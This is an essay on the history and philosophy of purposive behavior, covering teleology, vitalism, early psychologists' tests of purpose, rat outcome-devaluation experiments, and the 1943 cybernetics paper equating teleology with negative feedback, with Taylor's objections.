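# Theories of purposive behavior: negative feedback, directive correlation, goal-directed systems and biological function

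## What does it mean to say that something acts for a purpose, and why was this a scientific problem?

Teleology is the description or explanation of something by the end, goal or purpose it serves. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in a Latin treatise of 1728, from the Greek *telos*, "end" or "goal". Teleological explanation is much older than the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), Plato traced purpose in nature to a divine craftsman, while Aristotle placed it inside living things, as a principle that guides the growth of each one. Biologists still explain things by what they lead to when they write that the heart beats in order to pump blood, or that a turtle swims to the shore in order to lay her eggs.

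From the 1940s on, some engineers, biologists and philosophers tried to explain in plain causal terms what makes statements about purpose true. Many of them wanted to define "goal-directed" behavior, meaning roughly behavior that tends toward some state (the goal state) and adjusts to circumstances in doing so. They wanted the definition to apply to a rat, a kidney and a guided torpedo without implying that the torpedo had wishes. Most scientists of the time had reasons for being somewhat suspicious of talk about purpose.

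### Three worries about purpose

One worry is that explaining something by its purpose seems to make a later event explain an earlier one, and causes do not run in that direction. People say that the kidney is there to filter waste from the blood, but, as Garson points out in *Function and Teleology*, a kidney must already be part of the body before it can filter anything. The turtle raises the same difficulty, since its eggs reach the beach only after the swim.

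*Teleology*, by Tugby, answers this objection, taken literally, with the example of a knife. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and in that case there is no future cutting to cause anything. Whatever gives the knife its function must therefore lie in its present state or its past. This removes backward causation but leaves open the harder question of what that present or past fact is.

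For human beings the missing fact is easy to find. Someone who exercises for the sake of health thinks of future health before exercising. But applying this explanation to kidneys and spiders raises a second worry, that teleology attributes minds to mindless things. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives an example of this mistake. Hunting spiders of the genus *Portia* make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey. They appear to study the terrain first, and they lose sight of the prey on the way, so they seem to be following a plan. Experiments showed that the spider follows a rule of thumb, choosing its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision. An explanation in terms of plans would have been false and would have drawn attention away from the rule.

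Vitalism held that physics and chemistry cannot account for the goal-directed organization of living things and that some further, vital agent must be at work. Its most impressive evidence came from embryology. In 1888 the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux published an experiment in which he killed one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle. The other cell grew into half an embryo, as one would expect if each cell carried the makings of its own half. Three years later Hans Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos until one cell died or the two separated. In *The Foundations of the Physiology of Development*, he reports that by the first evening the surviving cell had divided into an open hemisphere of about two hundred cells, half of the normal form. Driesch expected a half-larva, but by the next morning the hemisphere had closed into a small sphere, which became a complete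 larva, normal in everything but size. He also squeezed eggs between glass plates, so that the dividing nuclei lay beside the wrong neighbors, and again the larvae were normal.

The embryos reached the usual end from a start that should have ruled it out. Driesch looked for a mechanical explanation for some years and turned to vitalism in 1899. He proposed an agent called "entelechy", which Bolduc (2023), in *On the Heuristic Value of Hans Driesch's Vitalism*, describes as a "nonspatial organizing agent" that drives the organism toward its purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap objected that entelechy supplied no new laws and so neither explained nor predicted anything. His objection seems right, but it counts only against Driesch's explanation, and the small larvae still had to be explained. Bolduc traces several later theories of development back to the attempt to account for them by gradients,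 fields and other physical means.

The three worries tend to lead into one another. A future cause is absurd, so people replace it with a present thought. An embryo has no thoughts, so they propose a vital agent instead. Many scientists preferred to avoid the subject. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought this an overreaction in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short paper that did much to reopen the subject. They wrote that teleology had been discredited chiefly because people defined it as a cause later in time than its effect. When scientists rightly rejected that idea, they also gave up the study of purpose.

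### Why biologists could not simply drop it

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought it misguided to try to rewrite every teleological sentence without "in order to", as some philosophers hoped to do. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) argued that physics can manage with "what?" and "how?", but biology also has to ask "why?", and that forbidding this question closes off a large area of research. William Harvey reportedly said that he thought of the circulation of the blood because he wondered why the veins had valves, which let blood through in only one direction. In the 1960s, biologists asked what the thymus, a gland in the chest, was for. Tugby recounts that their inquiry led to the T cells of the immune system and then to research on autoimmune disease and transplant rejection.

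Medicine depends on the same vocabulary. When the kidney's tiny filters swell in glomerulonephritis, a doctor will say that the kidney is malfunctioning. The doctor is comparing what the kidney does with what it is supposed to do. A complete description of the swollen organ's chemistry would not contain that comparison, because chemical terms do not specify what a kidney is supposed to do.

Darwin's theory of natural selection explains, without a designer, how animals came to have organs that suit their needs. But it does not explain what it means for a process to aim at something, or why the regulation of body temperature should count as an example when a river's flow to the sea should not. Biologists who took up the ideas of Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore split the problem in two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. They used negative feedback to explain purposive activity,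 and natural selection to explain why organisms contain feedback systems at all. In negative feedback, the gap between the present state and the goal state drives a change that reduces the gap.

### Four examples

Much of the argument turns on a handful of simple systems.

A thermostat holds a room near a set temperature. In old-fashioned ones, a strip of two metals bends as the air warms or cools, switching the heating off or on. Most people would say the thermostat works toward the set temperature, if only in the sense that a machine can work toward anything.

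A target-seeking torpedo steers by signals it picks up from a ship, so when the ship turns, the torpedo turns too. Most people would say that the torpedo is pursuing the ship. Rosenblueth and colleagues contrasted it with a gun, which someone can fire either for a purpose or at random, and with a clock, whose orderly movement leads to no final condition.

The kidney is part of a system that keeps the water content of mammalian blood at about 90%. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* sets out the simplified physiology that philosophers use, in which the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. After a long drink or a long run in the heat, both rates change to bring the level back. Most people accept that this organ system really has a goal, though it involves no thought.

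The last example is a marble in a bowl. When released anywhere on the side, it rolls back and forth until it settles at the bottom, and it returns there if flicked. Like the kidney, the marble ends in the same state from many starting points and recovers from disturbance, but hardly anyone believes that it is trying to reach the bottom. This resemblance has given theorists a great deal of trouble.

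These verdicts are standard in the literature, and theorists have mostly treated them as data, but they can be disputed. Mayr came to think that human artifacts are only analogs of goal-directed organisms, which would exclude the thermostat and the torpedo. Okasha raises the more radical doubt that the cases usually counted as goal-directed may have nothing in common except that they prompt human observers to see an aim in them.

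### Goals and functions

Everyday speech uses "purpose" for both goals and functions, which need separate treatment. A goal belongs to a process, a piece of behavior, or the whole system that behaves. A function is what a part or trait is for. A thermostat's goal is a room at the set temperature, while the function of the metal strip inside it is to register the temperature. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, as Okasha remarks, but not what their goal is, because antlers do not do anything that could achieve a goal.

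Behavior can have both a goal and a function, and the two are often the same. Attracting a mate, for example, is both the goal and the function of a bird's courtship dance. But goal and function can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of the day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that they keep the light around them roughly constant, so constant light is the goal. Wright thought the function was to provide a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha says the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but keeps Wright's distinction between the movement's goal and its function.

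A theory of goals has to explain how a system can reach the same state under changing conditions, so it concerns the system's behavior or mechanism. A theory of function has to distinguish a part's function from its other effects. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Some theories define a part's function as its contribution to a goal of the system that contains it, and these require a theory of goals first. Others explain function by past selection, without reference to goals.

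### Behavior, mechanism and history

Theories also differ in the kind of fact they count as relevant. For the torpedo, this could be its observable behavior (its track bends each time the ship changes course), its internal mechanism (it contains a sensor, a circuit and a rudder) or its history (a navy ordered it built to sink ships).

A behavioral account defines purpose by what an outside observer can observe. Rosenblueth and colleagues described their method as studying an object's output and the relation of output to input, leaving out its inner structure. This approach is attractive because a definition that doesn't mention materials can cover both organisms, which consist largely of proteins and other colloids, and torpedoes, which consist of metal.

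Mechanistic accounts define purpose by a system's internal workings. For Mayr, a process is goal-directed when a program controls it, meaning coded or prearranged information that leads the process to its goal. The program exists before the process begins, so the future goal doesn't have to cause anything in the present. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that people can't see these programs, yet can distinguish goal-directed processes from others with some confidence, so their judgment must rest on something else. Okasha rightly finds this objection weak, because people can recognize a thing without knowing what makes it that thing, as they did with water long before they knew any chemistry. Okasha also makes a stronger objection to Mayr's account, that genes respond to their surroundings far too much for "program" to be more than a metaphor.

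Historical accounts look to the past and have been used mainly for functions. On these accounts, pumping blood is the heart's function because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and breed by doing it, which is partly why hearts exist today. Suppose that an explosion in a scrapyard happened to produce an exact copy of the torpedo. On a behavioral or mechanistic account, the copy would have the same goal as the original, since it would chase ships equally well and use the same circuit to do so. On a strictly historical account, its rudder would have no function, since nobody put it there to steer and no process of selection favored it.

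### What a theory has to get right

Four tests for a definition of purpose recur in the literature. The first is that the definition must include the clear cases, such as the kidney. A definition that required conscious thought would fail this test because it would exclude nearly everything that the theorists of the 1940s hoped to explain.

A definition of purposive behavior must also exclude things that clearly do not act for a purpose. If it includes the marble, it also includes a swinging pendulum that comes to rest and almost any other physical process that settles into equilibrium. According to Bedau, Nagel himself conceded that a term that applied to nearly every process would be superfluous because it would mark no difference.

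A theory must also allow for failure. A torpedo can miss its target, and a salmon swimming upriver toward the stream where it hatched is still heading there even if the stream has dried up. So the goal cannot be whatever the behavior brings about. This test is hard to satisfy together with the previous one. If the marble sticks to a spot of glue halfway down the bowl, nobody would say that it has failed, and a theory that lets the salmon fail must explain why the marble does not.

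Finally, the theory has to identify the goal. A torpedo that homes on the sound of a ship's propellers approaches the ship, approaches the loudest noise nearby, and keeps the sound equally strong on its left and right sides. All three descriptions fit the same movement, so establishing that the torpedo has a goal does not determine which of them describes that goal.

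## What did early psychologists take as the sign of purpose in behavior?

Early psychologists held that an observer could recognize purpose in behavior when the end stayed fixed while the means varied. William James stated this rule in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), half a century before the cyberneticians wrote about torpedoes. Most later proposals either restate his rule or add a condition to it.

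In James's examples, an obstacle changes where inanimate objects end up but changes only the route that a person or animal takes. Iron filings fly to a magnet and stick to it, but if someone covers the magnet's poles with a card, the filings press against the card and never travel around its edge. Romeo is drawn to Juliet as the filings are to the magnet, but when there is a wall in the way he climbs it or finds a way round. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water under an upturned jar stay trapped at the top, although a short detour downward would free them. A frog in the same position bumps against the glass, explores, and eventually swims down and out under the rim.

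James took the pursuit of future ends with a choice of means as the mark of mind, and he used it to decide which bodily movements belonged in a book on psychology. Physiologists had already applied the same test in the laboratory and got awkward results.

### The headless frog

If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the stump moves about uselessly. Many frogs then pause and wipe the knee with the left foot. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the writer George Henry Lewes argued that mere machinery could not do this, since the right trigger of a shotgun doesn't fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. They concluded that the leg moves for the purpose of removing the acid. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres could still escape from under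 a glass bell by swimming down and around the rim. James used this same behavior to distinguish the frog from the bubbles.

James reported these arguments without endorsing them. He also observed that the wiping movements can be as regular as those of a jumping-jack on a string. The experiments imply either that a spinal cord has a mind of its own or that an animal can vary its means without one. The second seems more likely. A cord with two wiping reflexes, one of which needs longer irritation to set it off, would produce the same pause and the same change of foot. The frog would still differ from the filings in having a second method available, but this difference would no longer prove that the frog has a mind.

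### Evidence of a mind

William McDougall, a British psychologist who moved to Harvard in 1920, continued to treat varied striving as evidence of a mind. In one of his examples, a guinea pig is taken from its hole and set down on the grass. It runs back, and if something blocks its way, it keeps trying to get past until it succeeds or is exhausted, whereas a billiard ball just rebounds from the cushions it hits. In a 1923 textbook, he listed six marks of purposive behavior. The activity begins spontaneously, continues after the stimulus that set it off has ceased, and changes direction. It stops once it has brought about a particular change in the animal's situation, and the animal often prepares for that change. The activity also becomes more effective with repetition.

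In the chapter on what he called "hormic psychology" in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, McDougall argued that striving toward a goal cannot be reduced to mechanical steps. He began with people, who foresee a result, want it and act to get it, and then extended that explanation to animals. He thought scientists rejected such explanations because they confused the natural purposes of organisms with the purposes theologians had attributed to a Creator. He gave the usual answer to the worry about backward causation in human beings, which is that a person foresees the result before acting.

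Explaining purpose by foresight works well enough for people but less well for a nesting bird. McDougall himself granted that the bird probably foresees only the immediate effect of each step, yet the steps together lead to a reared brood. If the bird does not foresee the brood, foresight cannot be what keeps the end the same while the bird's actions vary.

### What Perry required beyond tendency

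Ralph Barton Perry, a philosopher at Harvard, wanted to study purpose as an objective fact about behavior. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), he asked what would have to be true for an event to happen for the sake of its result. Leading to the result is not enough, since every event leads to something. When a ball slows to a stop, rest is only the last phase of its motion and does no more to determine that motion than any earlier phase. People say the ball tends toward rest because that phase looks different from the others. Perry said the same of water cooling toward ice and of the universe running down, and his reasoning would also cover the marble in its bowl.

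Living things do something more, which Perry called complementary adjustment: they act so that their response and a change in the environment together give a constant result. In the simplest, compensatory form, the organism returns to its earlier state. If *O*₁ is that state, *E* the effect of the environment and *R* the effect of the response, then

*O*₁ + *E* + *R* = *O*₁.

Perry attached three conditions. The environment must vary independently of the organism, a disturbance must release energy that the organism holds in reserve, and the response must cancel the disturbance. A candle flame fails the last condition because it does nothing to oppose a gust of wind and regains its shape only because the gust has stopped. A house with a furnace and a thermostat passes, since the furnace makes up for the cold while the cold lasts. So does a steam engine with a governor that regulates its speed.

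Two other forms are more complicated. In progressive adjustment, as in growth, the sum moves step by step toward a final value. The environment and the organism might contribute 1 and 1, then 3 and 0, then 5 and −1, giving sums of 2, 3 and 4. In preparatory adjustment, the organism begins its response before the disturbance arrives. A bird's whole flight south in autumn offsets the winter cold it would have met by staying, though its first movements do not offset the mild chill of the day it makes them.

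Perry still hesitated to call any of this purpose. All three forms follow a rule, *E* + *R* = *C*, where *C* is the constant or orderly result. Under this rule, the stimulus determines the response. The result describes the rule, but the response does not occur *because of* the result. For the result to be the independent variable, the response would have to occur when it led to a certain outcome and not otherwise. Perry saw no absolute objection to calling a thermostat's behavior purposive, but thought it more useful to keep the word for behavior that an organism can modify.

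In a paper the following year, Perry explained how learning meets this demand. According to Nahas (2025) in *Organisms as Agents*, he distinguished a "higher propensity", which keeps an animal trying and determines what counts as success, from the "lower propensities", the particular acts it tries. The animal keeps an act because it worked, which makes the act a means to an end. The results of earlier attempts select the act, not future results. The philosopher Richard Taylor later remarked that Perry had anticipated the cyberneticians, though Perry's strict definition requires more than their torpedo could do.

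Edwin Holt, who taught at Harvard alongside Perry, counted much simpler behavior as purposive. He imagined a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on one side that works a fin on the other, so that light makes it turn in circles. With a second spot and fin arranged the other way round, it swims toward the light. Each reflex alone is only a twitch, but Holt considered the creature's behavior purposive because its movement as a whole depends on an object in its surroundings.

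### Tolman's cat

Edward Tolman, who studied under both men, took a position between them. According to Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), he was the first to see that understanding animal behavior required studying the concepts of purpose and knowledge by experiment. In *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), Tolman drew on an experiment by the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who shut a hungry kitten in a box with food outside. The kitten clawed, bit and squeezed for minutes until it accidentally opened the door by pulling a wire loop or lifting a latch. Over repeated trials, it gradually learned how to get out.

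Perry thought a cat's behavior in the box was purposive chiefly because the cat came to select the successful act. Tolman replied that a single trial was enough to show purpose, since even a cat that never improved would be hitting about in order to get out. On his analysis, hunger sets up a "determining adjustment", an internal state that readies a whole class of acts. Features of the box then trigger one act after another until some act removes the hunger, and with it the adjustment. Tolman thought the whole sequence was mechanical, and that someone who knew enough about the cat and the box could predict every scratch.

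Tolman's definition excludes a gas molecule that moves about in various ways in a box until it gets out through a small hole, because nothing inside the molecule set it moving in search of the hole, and it does not stop moving when it has escaped. The definition also allows purposive activity to end without fulfilling its purpose. The cat may become frightened and hide instead of eating when the door opens, or it may wear itself out.

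Tolman's view later moved closer to Perry's. A reviewer of his 1932 book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, reported that Tolman now defined purpose by persistence and "docility", meaning teachableness. According to the reviewer, Tolman thought experiments could demonstrate both even in *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal. The reviewer welcomed a psychologist's using words like "purpose" without fear of "metaphysical bogeys".

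By then Tolman had also changed his mind about whether purpose was inferred from behavior. In the mid-1920s he had criticized McDougall for making that inference. Tolman used "purpose" to mean only the pattern of persisting until the goal was reached, not something hidden in the animal. His student Zing-Yang Kuo objected that Tolman was making inferences too. According to Nahas, Tolman conceded this in 1928 but maintained that an inferred purpose could still be objective, since he did not define it by how it feels.

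Kuo seems to have been right. As with the torpedo, an observer often cannot see from the movements alone which of several goals they serve. After the concession, Tolman and McDougall disagreed about what to infer. McDougall inferred desire and foresight, as people experience them. Tolman inferred an internal state that he could characterize by what causes it, what behavior it produces and what ends it.

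### From behavior to wounds and blood

The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell applied five similar signs to the whole of biology in a 1945 book, one chapter of which was later abridged as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018). First, action stops when the organism reaches the goal and usually continues if it does not. Second, the organism may vary its methods, or use one more when another fails. Third, it can reach the same goal in different ways. Fourth, it can reach the same goal from different starting points. Fifth, conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

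Some of Russell's best cases come from very simple animals. *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives attached in a tube, first bends away when an experimenter directs a stream of carmine particles at it. If the particles keep coming, it reverses the beating of its cilia to drive them off. It then contracts into its tube repeatedly for ten or fifteen minutes. Finally it breaks loose and swims away to make a new tube elsewhere. The order of the early steps can vary, so this is not a fixed routine. Russell also described dung beetles that had lost both hind legs and both middle legs and still tried to roll their balls, pushing with the stumps and the tip of the abdomen. A beetle without its front legs, however, was helpless.

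Russell also asked what happens when something other than the animal's own effort brings about the goal. A rabbit that has lost blood usually makes new red cells until their number is back to normal, and a rabbit given extra blood destroys the surplus. If an experimenter bleeds a rabbit and quickly replaces the lost blood by transfusion, the rabbit does neither. An overturned beetle stops struggling when someone gives it an object to cling to. These cases show that the end state turns off the activity that usually produces it, even when something else has produced that state.

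Russell conceded that a stone rolling downhill also comes to a definite stop, and that a physical system can reach the same equilibrium from different starting points. He thought the difference lay in active persistence and the use of alternative means. Like McDougall, he denied that mechanism could explain this, but he thought the striving was usually unconscious. His examples support his list of signs better than they support his claim that mechanism can't explain them. If a shortage of red cells stimulates a rabbit's body to produce more and a surplus stimulates it to destroy some, both responses should stop when the count returns to normal, without any striving. The philosophers Braithwaite and Nagel later tried to state signs like Russell's formally, as plasticity and persistence.

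### Swimming rats and spoiled food

Tolman's circle used changes of means to test a rival theory, that a rat learns a maze as a chain of movements in which each sets off the next. In 1930 D. A. Macfarlane, at Berkeley, trained rats to swim through a flooded maze to food. Once they knew the route, he put in a floor so that they had to wade, which involved quite different movements and sensations. The rats were briefly disrupted when they first met the floor, but then went on to the food with few wrong turns.

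This is strong evidence against the chain of movements but weaker evidence of purpose, because the rats may have learned to go left at one corner and right at another, using whatever movements got them there. The sight of each corner would then be enough to produce the turn, and a rat might follow the same route even if it no longer wanted the food at the end.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a way to test for this in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and received another kind without having to press. Then, with no lever available, the experimenters paired one of the foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats would no longer eat it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced food. Rats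 averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats averse to the free food.

All the rats in this "outcome-devaluation" test had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. No pellets arrived during the final test, so the rats could not have been learning then that pressing led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought this food and that this food was now bad.

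Varying the means does not by itself show that an animal knows what its action achieves. A headless frog with a second wiping reflex can switch feet without representing what wiping achieves. James's cases change only the obstacle, whereas Adams and Dickinson changed the value of the end while keeping the lever and the movement the same. Their experiment comes close to what Perry had asked for in 1917, a case in which the response depends on the result.

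The test can also separate two kinds of behavior that look the same. Adams reported in 1982 that after 100 rewarded presses, rats pressed less once the food was spoiled, but after 500 they kept pressing regardless. Psychologists call the early pressing goal-directed and the later pressing a habit. This sense of "goal-directed" is narrower than the one most theorists of purpose have intended, and it would exclude the thermostat and probably *Stentor*.

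Neuroscientists have used the test to look for the brain circuits behind each kind of control, and it has been influential in research on addiction. One theory holds that drug use begins as goal-directed action and becomes a habit. The psychologist Lee Hogarth disputed that theory in 2020, arguing that the evidence better supports excessive goal-directed choice of the drug, especially when people are distressed. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through extended training. Researchers using the test also infer habit from a failure to respond to devaluation, which can have other causes. A rat that keeps pressing the lever may be acting from habit, or it may not have learned the aversion well enough or connected it with the food that the lever used to bring.

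## Is purpose the same as negative feedback?

A guided torpedo would fail the test that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats, because it cannot learn that the ship ahead is no longer worth hitting. Rosenblueth and colleagues still classed it with animals that steer toward a target, since signals from the target correct the course of both. Their 1943 paper equated only "teleological" behavior with negative feedback, and they used that term more narrowly than most writers do. People often remember the paper as claiming that purpose itself is negative feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues called a wider class of behavior "purposeful", and their definition of that class caused them the most trouble.

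The paper grew out of a wartime air-defense problem. According to Malapi-Nelson's *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015), an anti-aircraft shell could take twenty seconds to reach the height where it was meant to explode, and by then the plane might be two miles further on, so a gunner who aimed at the plane would miss it. Gun crews already had "predictors", early analog computers that took soldiers' estimates of a plane's speed and height and worked out where to point the gun. These did reasonably well against slow bombers but badly against fighters, which could swerve. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a better predictor, which would extrapolate statistically from the plane's earlier positions. The project failed, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to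 think of purposeful behavior as action that narrows the gap between the present state and an intended one. Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist who had worked on the body's self-regulation at Harvard, brought animals into the account.

### A tree of distinctions

The authors called their method of relating output to input "behavioristic", in contrast to a "functional" study of an object's structure and organization. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that changes the object. They defined behavior as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Because this definition covers nearly everything, they divided behavior into successively narrower classes.

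They first divided behavior by its source of energy. Behavior is active if the object itself supplies the energy, perhaps from a store, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside, as it does for a thrown stone or a soaring bird.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behavior into random and purposeful. It is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For the torpedo, this would presumably be contact with the ship. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, but holds that voluntary action makes the concept of purpose unavoidable. Someone who decides to drink water selects that purpose, not a sequence of muscle contractions, and the movements follow automatically. The paper suggests that physiologists had learned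 so little about voluntary action by stimulating the motor regions of the brain because the stimulation set off a movement but not a purpose.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) denied that all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel so that it doesn't favor any result, and a clock or a gun has no goal of its own. But the paper called servomechanisms, machines that seek a target, like the torpedo, or hold a setting, "intrinsically purposeful".

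"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" next divides purposeful behavior by whether signals from the goal guide it while it is under way. They guide the torpedo, but probably not a snake striking at a frog, because the strike is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles. Someone can also set a machine to run into a lamp even though the machine cannot detect light. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior controlled by feedback.

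Finally, feedback behavior may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, while a cat runs toward the place where the mouse is going to be. This is first-order prediction, since the cat extrapolates only one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a bow is of a higher order still. An animal's senses limit what it can predict. A bloodhound on a trail makes no prediction, in the authors' view, because scent gives it information about space but not about time. They thought that the nervous system also limits prediction, and that one difference between humans and other mammals may be the order of prediction they can reach. They offered no experiments to support this.

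Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow recognized that other classifications were possible. They preferred theirs because it singled out prediction and because the same broad classes applied to machines and living things.

### How a correction can make things worse

Negative feedback is easiest to see in a simple calculation. Let *e* be the error, the distance between a machine's present position and its goal. Suppose that at each step the machine measures *e* and moves back by *k* times that amount, where *k* is the strength of the correction. The error at the next step is then

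*e*ₙ₊₁ = *e*ₙ − *k* *e*ₙ = (1 − *k*) *e*ₙ.

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. The error shrinks toward zero only if 1 − *k* is between −1 and 1, so *k* must be between 0 and 2.

| Strength of correction, *k* | Multiplier, 1 − *k* | Error at successive steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 8, 12, 18, 27 | Positive feedback: the machine moves away from the goal |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Smooth approach |
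| 1.5 | −0.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | Overshoots, but settles |
| 2 | −1 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | Swings back and forth forever |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.28 | Swings grow without limit |

With *k* = 2.2, every correction is in the right direction but too large. The machine passes the goal and ends up further away on the other side, which produces an even larger correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this problem in a machine that chases a moving light. If it overshoots badly when the light moves, it receives a stronger stimulus to turn the other way, overshoots again, and eventually misses the light altogether.

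They also observed that feedback with too little damping to calm the swings can turn from negative to positive at certain frequencies. A delay can cause this. Suppose that *k* is only 1.2 but the machine acts on a reading that is one step old, so that *e*ₙ₊₁ = *e*ₙ − 1.2 *e*ₙ₋₁. With current readings, the error would have run 10, −2, 0.4 and soon vanished. With old ones, it runs 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.12. When the error is −2, the machine is close to its target, but it is still responding to the earlier 10, so it moves another 12 units in the same direction and increases the error instead of reducing it.

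According to Nahas, Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether people had a similar problem, a disorder in which a patient who tried to pick up a pencil would overshoot and go into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth immediately replied that they did. Doctors called it purpose tremor and associated it with injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when the patient tries to drink from a glass, the hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

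Their evidence was a resemblance between two patterns of movement, which justified a hypothesis for physiologists to test but little more. The patients do show that a movement can have a purpose and still fail, since the patient clearly means to drink even as the movement goes further and further off course. A theory based on error correction can allow for this, because the goal is the state that the corrections are measured against, even if the hand never reaches it.

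### Why nothing acts from the future

In the formula, the next error depends only on errors that have already occurred. The torpedo's rudder responds to the sound reaching it now, and the resulting turn changes the sound that reaches it a moment later. The later collision with the ship plays no part in the steering. The same is true when a system predicts. A cat can extrapolate only from where the mouse has been, so if the mouse doubles back, the cat arrives at the wrong place. Explaining how these systems behave therefore doesn't require a future event to cause a present one.

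Rosenblueth and colleagues made the stronger and stranger claim that purposefulness, as they defined it, is "quite independent of causality". Nahas suggests that they may have meant to contrast causes that act in a line with causes that act in a circle, or to offer purpose as a useful description rather than an explanation. He thinks it most likely that they assigned causes to the study of an object's inner workings and purpose to the study of its behavior, so that asking whether a purpose is a cause would confuse two kinds of inquiry. This reading fits their closing words best, but if purpose has nothing to do with causes, it is hard to see how discovering a feedback loop could explain why the torpedo reaches the ship.

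*The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of control devices, has a better version of the argument, in which present causes have present effects but the chain of causes runs in a loop. In a toilet tank, falling water lowers a float, which opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes. This explains why the tank stops filling at the right level without mentioning the future. The 1943 paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, is also right that teleology, in its sense, is compatible with determinism. The formula above is completely deterministic, as a clock is, even though it corrects errors and a clock does not.

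### Two tensions in the paper

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behavior "may be considered to require negative feed-back", yet on the same page it introduces a class of purposeful behavior without feedback. Nahas attributes the contradiction to two senses of "feedback". In the weak sense, a signal from the goal only has to start the behavior, as the sight of a frog starts a snake's strike. In the strong sense, signals from the goal have to keep guiding the behavior.

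This covers the snake only by stretching the word "feedback", since a signal that arrives before a movement carries no information about what the movement has achieved. It does not cover the machine that someone has set to run into a lamp, because that machine receives no signal from the lamp. The person who set it may have watched the lamp, but then the feedback was in the person's behavior. It seems better to keep the paper's classification and drop the sentence that contradicts it. Under that classification, behavior can be purposeful without feedback, so purpose and feedback are not the same.

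The second tension is that the authors said they would leave out an object's inner structure but defined teleological behavior by what controls it, which sounds like a fact about that structure. Nahas defends them by arguing that they defined feedback entirely by inputs and outputs. An experimenter can test for feedback without opening the machine, by moving the lamp while the machine is heading toward it and seeing whether the machine turns. The test would give the same result for a photoelectric cell as for an eye, which it must if the definition is to cover both machines and animals.

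The defense works up to a point, but the paper's own snake example relies on the speed of nerve impulses, which is a fact about the inside of a snake. A record of behavior may also fail to distinguish control from mere settling. A cup of coffee that is 8 degrees warmer than the room might be 4, then 2, then 1 degree warmer at equal intervals, exactly like the machine with *k* = 0.5. Nothing in the coffee measures the difference and acts to reduce it, but saying so describes the mechanism rather than the behavior. This likeness between control and settling later became known as the equilibrium problem, and theorists who wanted to define purpose by behavior had to address it.

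### Taylor's counterexamples

Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) drew wide attention to these ideas and led Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, to go back to the earlier paper. His *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) called it original and provocative but argued that its definitions were far too broad. Taylor objected first to the definition of "behavior". If the word means any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, a still object behaves whenever the things around it move. This objection is correct but does little harm, because the paper already treated the term as too wide and relied on later divisions to narrow it.

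Taylor's complaint about "correlation" is more serious. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses the word once and never defines it. In ordinary use, Taylor noted, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. But a stone that comes to rest anywhere stands in a definite spatial relation to the ground and to every nearby tree. If that is enough for a goal, every process that ends has a goal, and the definition does not distinguish purposeful behavior from any other kind.

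Taylor supported the point with examples, two of which Nahas reports. If someone adds a weight to a roulette wheel so that it always stops at the same place, the wheel has a definite final condition and becomes purposeful. So does a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day, since its last movement coincides with another event. Malapi-Nelson reports a third example, in which a ship tows a torpedo by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. The torpedo turns when the ship turns, comes back into line if something knocks it sideways, and may eventually hit the ship, but it is not seeking anything.

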